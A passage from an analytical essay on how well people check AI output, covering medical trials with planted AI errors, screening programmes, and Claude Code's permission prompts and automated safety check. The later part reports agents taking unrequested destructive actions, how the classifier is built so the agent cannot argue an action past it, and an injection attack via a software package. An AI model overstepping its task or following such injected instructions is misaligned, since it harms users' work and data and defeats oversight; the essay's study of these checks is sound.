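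Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see. The teams made better choices about which children to investigate, without carrying out more investigations overall or investigating more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score let them concentrate on what had changed instead of searching through a family's history. Grimon and Mills estimate from simulations that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide by itself was neither legal nor practical.

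### Time, information and authority

| | Cigna doctors | Allegheny County screeners | Teams in the child protection trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 1.2 seconds on average | No figure | Minutes |
| Information used | A mismatch of codes, according to former employees | The call and the family's records | The report, the family's records and colleagues' views |
| Authority to disagree | Formal responsibility for each denial | Supervisor's approval needed to override the highest scores | Full discretion |
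| Result | Share of wrong denials unknown | Followed faulty scores less often | 21% fewer injury admissions with the tool |

Time, information and authority vary together in these cases, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes. The organisations' aims differ too. A child protection agency has good reason to avoid both missed abuse and needless investigations, whereas PxDx made it cheap to reject small claims.

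Formal authority alone does not make review effective. Cigna's doctors were responsible for the denials they signed, but that responsibility meant little if they never saw the file. The Allegheny screeners had less freedom in high-scoring cases but still disagreed with the tool, because they had the information to do so. A few minutes per case may be enough if reviewers have the relevant records.

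Reviewers' authority matters more when they can be punished for disagreeing with the system. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of an algorithm's forecast or risk discipline. On a 20-day forecast, that margin is less than five hours, so staff who gave one patient an extra day would exceed it unless other patients left early. Like the operators the EDPS describes, they might recognise a wrong forecast and follow it anyway.

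Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who may stop an agent, demand a rerun or challenge a result, and count that work as part of the person's job. Study participants can reject an AI's answer without asking a supervisor or missing a target. Experiments can measure whether people notice an error, but they probably overstate how often people at work would act on it.

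## Trials and field studies of clinicians using AI

Radiologists allow the most direct comparison between experiments and everyday work, because researchers have both tested them with planted AI errors and followed them through screening programmes with hundreds of thousands of patients. The results seem to conflict. In experiments, radiologists usually make mistakes when the AI does, but in screening programmes, those who use AI find more cancers.

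### How a radiologist checks an AI reading

In German breast screening, two radiologists independently read four X-ray images of each woman. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, they recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound and sometimes a biopsy. The PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), examined what happened when 12 screening sites added an AI program called Vara.

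The program tags an examination as "normal" when it rates it as clearly unsuspicious, as it did for 57% of examinations. It also has a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rates as highly suspicious. The radiologist first reads these examinations without help. If the radiologist calls one normal, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts a second look, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the alert. For all other examinations, the program provides no assessment.

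Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those without a label and 99 seconds on safety-net cases. A content moderator in India spends about as long on a post as these radiologists spent on an examination tagged normal. But radiologists have specialist training and a second reader, and those in PRAIM were also taught what the program's labels mean. An unsure radiologist can also ask for more evidence, while a participant in an online study usually has to guess.

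A medical licence makes a named person responsible for the decision. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that a doctor may face liability for following wrong advice or for rejecting good advice. But feedback is uneven, because a biopsy soon shows whether a suspicion was right, while a cancer that everyone missed may not be found for years.

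Other programmes use AI differently. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three arrangements: AI can replace one of two readers, sort examinations by risk, or advise the radiologist before the decision. The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology tested the third arrangement, which involves the most interaction between the radiologist and the AI.

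### Planted errors in mammograms and brain scans

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly produced by a new AI system, which the researchers had in fact simulated. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

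| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced group had read mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. With correct advice they did almost as well as the most experienced radiologists, so experience made much difference only when the advice was wrong. A hospital that measured accuracy while its AI was working well could easily miss this difference.

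Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how well these radiologists would have done alone. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), made that comparison by having nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked harmless variations in the arteries as aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges. Inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings of these scans without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

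An AI system can also fail to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many errors, but the result suggests that the absence of a mark can reassure even qualified readers.

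Clinicians can read an image correctly and still make the wrong decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainees in breast imaging received wrong risk estimates from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases to which they had assigned the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI, so a study that scored only the categories would have missed most of the harm. Trainees chose the wrong category but the right management in 4.3% of evaluations.

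### Physicians given faulty language-model advice

AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, and Sánchez suggests this may be because detections are easier to check. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the marked spot, while checking a suggested diagnosis may take nearly as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources as they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the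 six recommendations.

Physicians who received faulty advice on some cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the group that received unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Three of the cases were the same for both groups, so the loss on the faulty ones was probably closer to 28 points. That is a large effect for advice that nobody had to use and that, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it does not show whether the course helped.

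The second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave six cases and advice from ChatGPT-5.1 to 72 physicians with AI training. The advice again contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating based on judgments by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

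That improvement is useful, but it may be smaller in practice. The researchers planted these errors, so other models had a fair chance of detecting them. When a model makes its own mistake, other models may make the same one, and the traffic light could then be green. The trial also tested both kinds of cue together, so it can't show which one helped.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors the AI made by itself. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical sources, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts can also be used to work out how they did when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

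| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians correct alone | Physicians correct after seeing CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

The 56-point gap between physicians' 90% accuracy with correct advice and 34% with wrong advice resembles the gaps that Dratsch and colleagues found, but wrong advice accounts for only 18 points of it. Without advice, physicians were already 21 points less accurate on the questions CORA got wrong, presumably because those questions were hard for everyone. Correct advice raised accuracy on the other questions by about 16 points. Comparing right with wrong advice, without an unaided score, can therefore make automation bias look worse than it is.

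CORA helped overall because it was right in 87.5% of the decisions. If physicians kept responding the same way, CORA would have to be wrong almost half the time before it did more harm than good. Like the Prolific participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer, but they would then have caught none of CORA's errors.

The citations affected whether physicians resisted CORA's errors. When a physician had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is large. The physicians looked at the evidence rather than accepting advice blindly, and the evidence misled them.

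The form of the advice matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning from the model raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. A single diagnosis or a ranked list of five made no clear difference.

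When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases if they had seen its reasoning and in 25–31% if they had seen a single diagnosis. If they had seen a ranked list of possible diagnoses, which resembles good medical practice, they matched its top choice in 63–80% of cases. Some would have made the same mistake alone, so these figures overstate how often radiologists followed the AI.

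### Results from screening programmes

The strongest evidence from routine care comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a woman's mammograms. The AI also marked suspicious findings. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings with AI, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026).

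AI-supported screening could find more cancers and still miss others, so Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. This difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's test for showing that AI was not meaningfully worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

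In PRAIM, at least one radiologist used AI to read the mammograms of 260,739 women, while radiologists read those of another 201,079 women without it. After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 found without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3. About 60% of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, so some of the gain may be overdiagnosis.

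PRAIM was not randomized. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI, and some used it to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. A laboratory study would prevent such switching, but supervisors at work often choose when to use a tool.

### Finding cancers and catching the AI's mistakes

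Both kinds of result can be right, partly because real screening AI makes fewer errors than the simulated system did. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 NHS mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The system flagged 54.1% of cancers and correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer. If 1% of women have cancer, which is typical of the screening populations in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), such a system is wrong in about 6% of examinations. Most of these errors are false alarms, and it misses a cancer in about one examination in 200.

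In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the AI's test suggestions were wrong. The very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong, which implies an overall accuracy of about 71%. With only 6% of suggestions wrong, the same radiologists would score about 80%, although they would be no better at catching errors. They might even be worse, if rare errors are harder to notice.

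Test sets with many cancers may also change how radiologists read. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* suggests that a higher share of cancers can unconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold for suspicion. *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI outperformed radiologists in reader studies but roughly matched their original readings of screening populations. This comparison isn't controlled, but it is consistent with radiologists reading differently in a test.

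A second reader also protects against the AI's misses. In the NHS eye-tracking study, radiologists caught 39% of the cancers the AI missed when they worked with it and 71% when they worked without it. At those rates, and if readers' misses are independent, one radiologist with AI and one without would together catch 82% (1 − 0.61 × 0.29), while two with AI would catch 63%. In PRAIM, only one of the two radiologists used the AI for 59% of the women in the AI group. But double reading can't be the whole explanation, because MASAI sent many examinations to a single reader, and a Korean study found 13.8% more cancers with AI in a programme that uses only one reader.

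The screening trials measure how many cancers the whole workflow finds, while the experiments measure how often people catch the AI's mistakes. One can improve while the other gets worse. In an invented example, 100 women have cancer and the AI flags 85. Radiologists working alone find 64 of those 85 and 10 of the 15 the AI would miss, or 74 in all. With AI, they find 75 of the 85 but only 6 of the 15, or 81 in all. Sensitivity rises by seven percentage points, roughly as in MASAI, even though radiologists catch fewer of the cancers the AI misses.

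PRAIM provides weak evidence that something like this happens. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the other group, radiologists reading without AI support found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the program rated normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. The tag may have made radiologists less likely to find a cancer, but they may also have switched to the old software when a supposedly normal examination worried them. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of these women, which simple inattention would not explain.

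At the average of 39 seconds, reading all 154,891 examinations once takes about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each of those 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, the increase in cancers found would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. So for this task, a programme could give up most of the human checking and lose few of the cancers it now finds. The calculation can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

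### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Sánchez describes an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. About 88% of its alerts were false, so a doctor who dismissed nearly all of them would usually be right.

An override rate (the share of alerts that doctors dismiss), like an approval rate, doesn't show how many of the decisions were correct. Of every 100 sepsis alerts, about 12 are genuine. Suppose doctors dismiss 90 of them. If the ten they act on are all genuine, 88 of the dismissals are justified and two are mistakes. If they pick the ten at random, about 11 of the dismissals are mistakes. The override rate is 90% in both cases, so researchers can only tell them apart by checking what later happened to the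 patients.

PRAIM's safety net shows how much the design of an alert matters. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and overrode 1,156 of them (52%). The 1,077 they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. So at least 9% of the alerts pointed to a cancer, close to the 12% of sepsis alerts that were genuine. Yet radiologists took the time to examine these cases and found cancers they would otherwise have missed.

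One likely reason is that the alerts were rare, appearing in about one in 117 examinations, whereas the sepsis program raised a false alarm for 17% of patients without sepsis. The safety net also appeared only after the radiologist had formed an opinion, and it marked the place to look. These figures are only indirect evidence about alert fatigue, because they don't show whether doctors paid less attention as alerts accumulated. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 rejections were justified. Some of those women may prove to have had cancer, and Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine the rejected cases after two to three years of follow-up.

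### Detection without AI after using it

Relying on AI could also affect how well doctors work without it. AI can mark possible growths on the live video during a colonoscopy. In one randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, it raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) from 40.4% to 54.8%.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards. The fall of six percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, HMP Global Learning Network reports. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News, in an article that The Hospitalist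 also carried, that they had expected a smaller effect.

The study was observational, so something other than AI could explain the fall. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so doctors may have been busier. The patients may also have differed, since more than half of the later colonoscopies used AI and those done without it may not have been typical.

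A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of colonoscopies before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their rate afterwards was no better than before.

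These results make a large, general loss of skill less likely but don't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish centres used it for some procedures and not others. Doctors who switch back and forth may keep waiting for a prompt that doesn't come, which would be a habit rather than a lost skill.

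### How far expertise protects

Expertise seems to make doctors less responsive to AI, whether it is right or wrong. The less experienced doctors who benefit most from AI are often also the least able to recognise its bad advice. Very experienced readers ignored the false aneurysm marks, and experienced colonoscopists in Norway did not measurably benefit from AI that helped their junior colleagues. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists.

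Expertise protects best against wrong AI advice when the AI points to something specific that the expert can judge at once, such as a supposed bulge in an artery. Even then the protection is incomplete, since the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still got more than half of the images wrong when the advice was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

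Expertise helps less when the AI leaves something out, because there is no claim to question. The NHS readers were trained for this task and still missed more cancers when the AI missed them too. Expertise also helps less when a wrong answer comes with convincing evidence. Of the 43 fully trained physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues, 20 had at least ten years of experience after their specialist training. The trial in Pakistan suggests that general instruction about AI is a poor substitute for knowing the subject. A doctor who has been warned that models make mistakes still has to work out which diagnosis is wrong.

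Experiments with non-specialists therefore probably overstate how often an experienced clinician would accept a visibly wrong finding. They may better predict how clinicians respond to a missing warning or a well-supported mistake, where expertise helps less.

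## Usage data and a paid-tester experiment on end users

Most end users check AI output alone, without a radiologist's training or a second reader. One product, the coding agent Claude Code, has evidence on both study participants and the people who supervise it in deployment. Anthropic's August 2026 report describes how users answered permission requests during their own work and how 1,053 paid testers answered a dangerous request in a study. Neither set of figures shows how many dangerous commands users catch in their own work.

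### Permission prompts and the automated check

In auto mode, a classifier replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or outside the task. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer route or asks the user. Permission prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

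Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier isn't given the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved, as it could with a person answering a permission prompt.

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Auto mode began to replace that default on 14 August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan. The usage figures in Anthropic's report predate the change.

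### What users approve

Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but plans also give people more to disagree with. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a bad approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky commands, so many of the rejected plans were probably harmless but unwanted.

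Approval prompts are also harder to judge than plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line.

Many users had arranged not to see the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Some rules allow any command, and many others allow any Python or JavaScript program, which is nearly as permissive. 62% of users had either turned the checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that still appeared and understates how much the agent did without anyone reviewing it.

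Standing permissions can lead to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the action's effect clear. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how risky either practice is.

The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that the habits extend beyond one product. Sixty-four percent of the developers often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely as the rest to approve actions this way (61% against 67%). They may feel responsible for the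 code but see the commands as an interruption.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action. These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many of them duplicates or implausibly fast. Still, another warning about rogue agents seems unlikely to change much.

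Developers who approve commands without reading them are not always careless. They may recognise a routine command at a glance, or prefer to watch the agent and interrupt it. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without prompts in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users in the same data also interrupted the agent more often, though The Decoder describes that increase as small. A count of rejected prompts does not measure this kind of supervision.

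### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired its testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the automated check's decisions on the same commands.

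| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

With this many testers, the margin of sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. Any remaining doubt is about what the figure measures and which people it describes.

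The testers would have added very little to the automated check. If either could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), six more than the check alone. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it let through. The 5% figure is based on six people, but it suggests that the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands.

The table leaves out false alarms. A checker that rejected every command would score 100%, and Anthropic's report doesn't include how often the testers rejected safe commands. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so it didn't get its high score by blocking nearly everything.

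The word "clearly" in "clearly dangerous" also matters. In Anthropic's test of an earlier version, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. Ambiguous cases like this are probably harder for people too, although a user at least knows what they meant. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently stress-tested an early version of the check.

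### Why the approval rate can't settle it

It is tempting to read the 97% and the 13.6% as two measurements of the same inattention. But the approval rate barely depends on how many dangerous commands people catch. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, an invented figure. Users who catch 13.6% of dangerous commands reject an average of 0.136 of them per 1,000 prompts, and users who catch every one reject 1. If both groups treat safe prompts alike, the difference in their approval rates is

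0.001 × (1 − 0.136) = 0.000864, or less than 0.09 percentage points.

If users went from missing most dangerous commands to catching all of them, a 97% approval rate would fall to about 96.91%. Anthropic's two published approval rates, 93% in the earlier post and 97% in August, differ by more than 40 times that drop. Even if one prompt in 100 were dangerous, perfect detection would lower approvals by less than a percentage point.

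Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but says such a high approval rate suggests that many users approve them without thinking. The rate alone isn't enough to show this, so the argument that users are inattentive depends on the experiment and on how closely its paid testers resemble actual users.

### From testers to users

The testers' loss from a missed error, L in the inequality p × d × L > c, was close to zero because deleting a file in the study environment destroyed nobody's work. For that reason, some may have approved the command even though they recognised it as dangerous. The vendor recorded what testers approved but not whether they noticed the danger.

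The testers also didn't know the codebase. Someone who has worked on a project for a year can see that a command targets the wrong folder, while a newcomer can't. The testers may not all have been developers. They are described as professional testers in Anthropic's text but as developers in a chart caption quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Testers who couldn't read shell commands would have had little chance of spotting a bad one.

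Study participants who know they are being evaluated may expect a trap, and so check the AI's work more carefully than real supervisors would. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. If they assumed it measured how much code they finished, the evaluation may have made them hurry instead.

Users have real files, customers and jobs to protect, and they know what they asked the agent to do. They also have deadlines, and habits formed over months of harmless prompts. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* adjusted how closely they checked an action based on time pressure and trust as well as its consequences.

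Users are probably better than the testers at stopping commands that would destroy their own work, but perhaps no better when the harm would fall on someone else, such as a customer whose data leaks. This is only a guess about the direction of the difference. To match the automated check on these commands, users would have to be more than six times as good as the testers, and owning the code seems unlikely to make that much difference alone.

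A smaller experiment shows how much the set-up affects the result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people with no technical background, from outside the software industry, to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. They blocked 59.6% of these, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

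Yan's participants had several advantages. The prompts described each action in plain language, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and participants had just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do. The two studies also define a miss differently, so neither 13.6% nor 59.6% is a general human detection rate. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were away.

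Planting such prompts in users' real work would measure their detection rate directly. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text that testers saw, so a company could do the same with employees who have agreed to occasional tests, without running anything harmful.

### The fall from 17% to 5%

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue may well explain part of the difference. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and the experiment could not measure whether any one tester's detection rate fell during a session.

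The testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start, because someone who approves requests without reading them gets through more in a session of a given length. In an invented example, careful testers reject 20% of dangerous commands and hasty testers reject 5%, however many prompts they have seen. If careful testers make up 80% of the early group, it rejects 17% (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5%). If only hasty testers reach 50 prompts before the dangerous one, the late group rejects 5%. The change in who was being tested could then explain the whole decline, even if no one got tired.

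The automated check blocked about the same share of dangerous commands early and late in the session, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognise. To show that the testers in the two groups were also comparable, the experimenters would have to assign the position of the dangerous command at random and account for everyone who stopped before reaching it. Anthropic's report doesn't explain how they chose the position or how many testers were in each group. Experiments that control the length of a session are better evidence on fatigue.

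### Comparing flagged sessions

The only evidence of harm from real work comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. An AI model graded how serious any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had requested the action. A 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm rated 7 or higher from an action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

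These are shares of flagged sessions, and the report doesn't give the rate at which the safety systems flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious unrequested harm, and the systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer unattended runs contain more that looks suspicious, the share would be 2.4%. Manual approval would look more than twice as bad even though the two modes were equally safe per session. Different flagging rates could also make auto mode's advantage look smaller than it is.

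Users had also chosen their own mode. Anthropic advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, and those who follow that advice will do more of their dangerous work under manual approval. An agent can delete rows from a live database only if it works on one, so these users are the most exposed to that kind of harm, and the severity scale gives it the most points.

The result still has some value, because the gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested and is in the same direction as the experiment's finding. But a trial that randomly assigned willing users to one mode or the other would be much stronger evidence.

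### Anthropic's interest and its caveats

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and its report also announces a new default. Auto mode lets the agent work for hours without interruption, which makes the company's larger models more useful. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), and it names satisfied customers. A finding that people are poor at approving commands supports the case for the product. The company also chose which measures to publish, and it doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't tell whether they favored the automated check.

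According to the report, however, auto mode "does not eliminate risk", and the check's 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks shouldn't be taken as its rate on real work. In the earlier post, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The experiment compares the check with people who mostly clicked through, so it can't show how the check compares with careful reviewers.

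Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to download a second, malicious package before running the tests. The request would look like ordinary setup, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop the attack.

Auto mode also changes what users supervise. If ten of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the check would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless actions, at the error rates in Anthropic's earlier tests. About one in six blocked actions would then be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions, so users would have much more reason to look closely when the agent asks about a blocked action. The agent would take the other two dangerous actions without asking the user.

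Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that people will use this advantage. In a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, seven of which went beyond the task. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, no more than the people who were asked about every action. A third group wrote standing rules and mostly chose to be asked each time. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. The study suggests that removing harmless prompts is not enough by itself to make people examine the rest, but eighteen actions are too few to cause much fatigue, so it doesn't rule out a benefit over a long working day.

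### How often chatbot users check answers

Developers are not typical AI users. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, found that about half of US adults use chatbots and about four in ten use them to look for information. These users seldom have to approve anything, but they have to decide for themselves when an answer needs checking and how to check it.

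Few people say they consistently check AI answers. In an April 2026 survey by the security company F-Secure, 29.9% of chatbot users said they checked answers regularly, 34.6% only sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never. Yet 89.5% considered checking fully or mostly their own responsibility. *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), a survey of 2,127 US adults by the marketing firm Clear Spark Digital, found that 17% consistently check and 78.5% had based a real decision on what an AI told them. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, and "regularly" is a looser standard than "consistently", so the gap between 30% and 17% may mean little.

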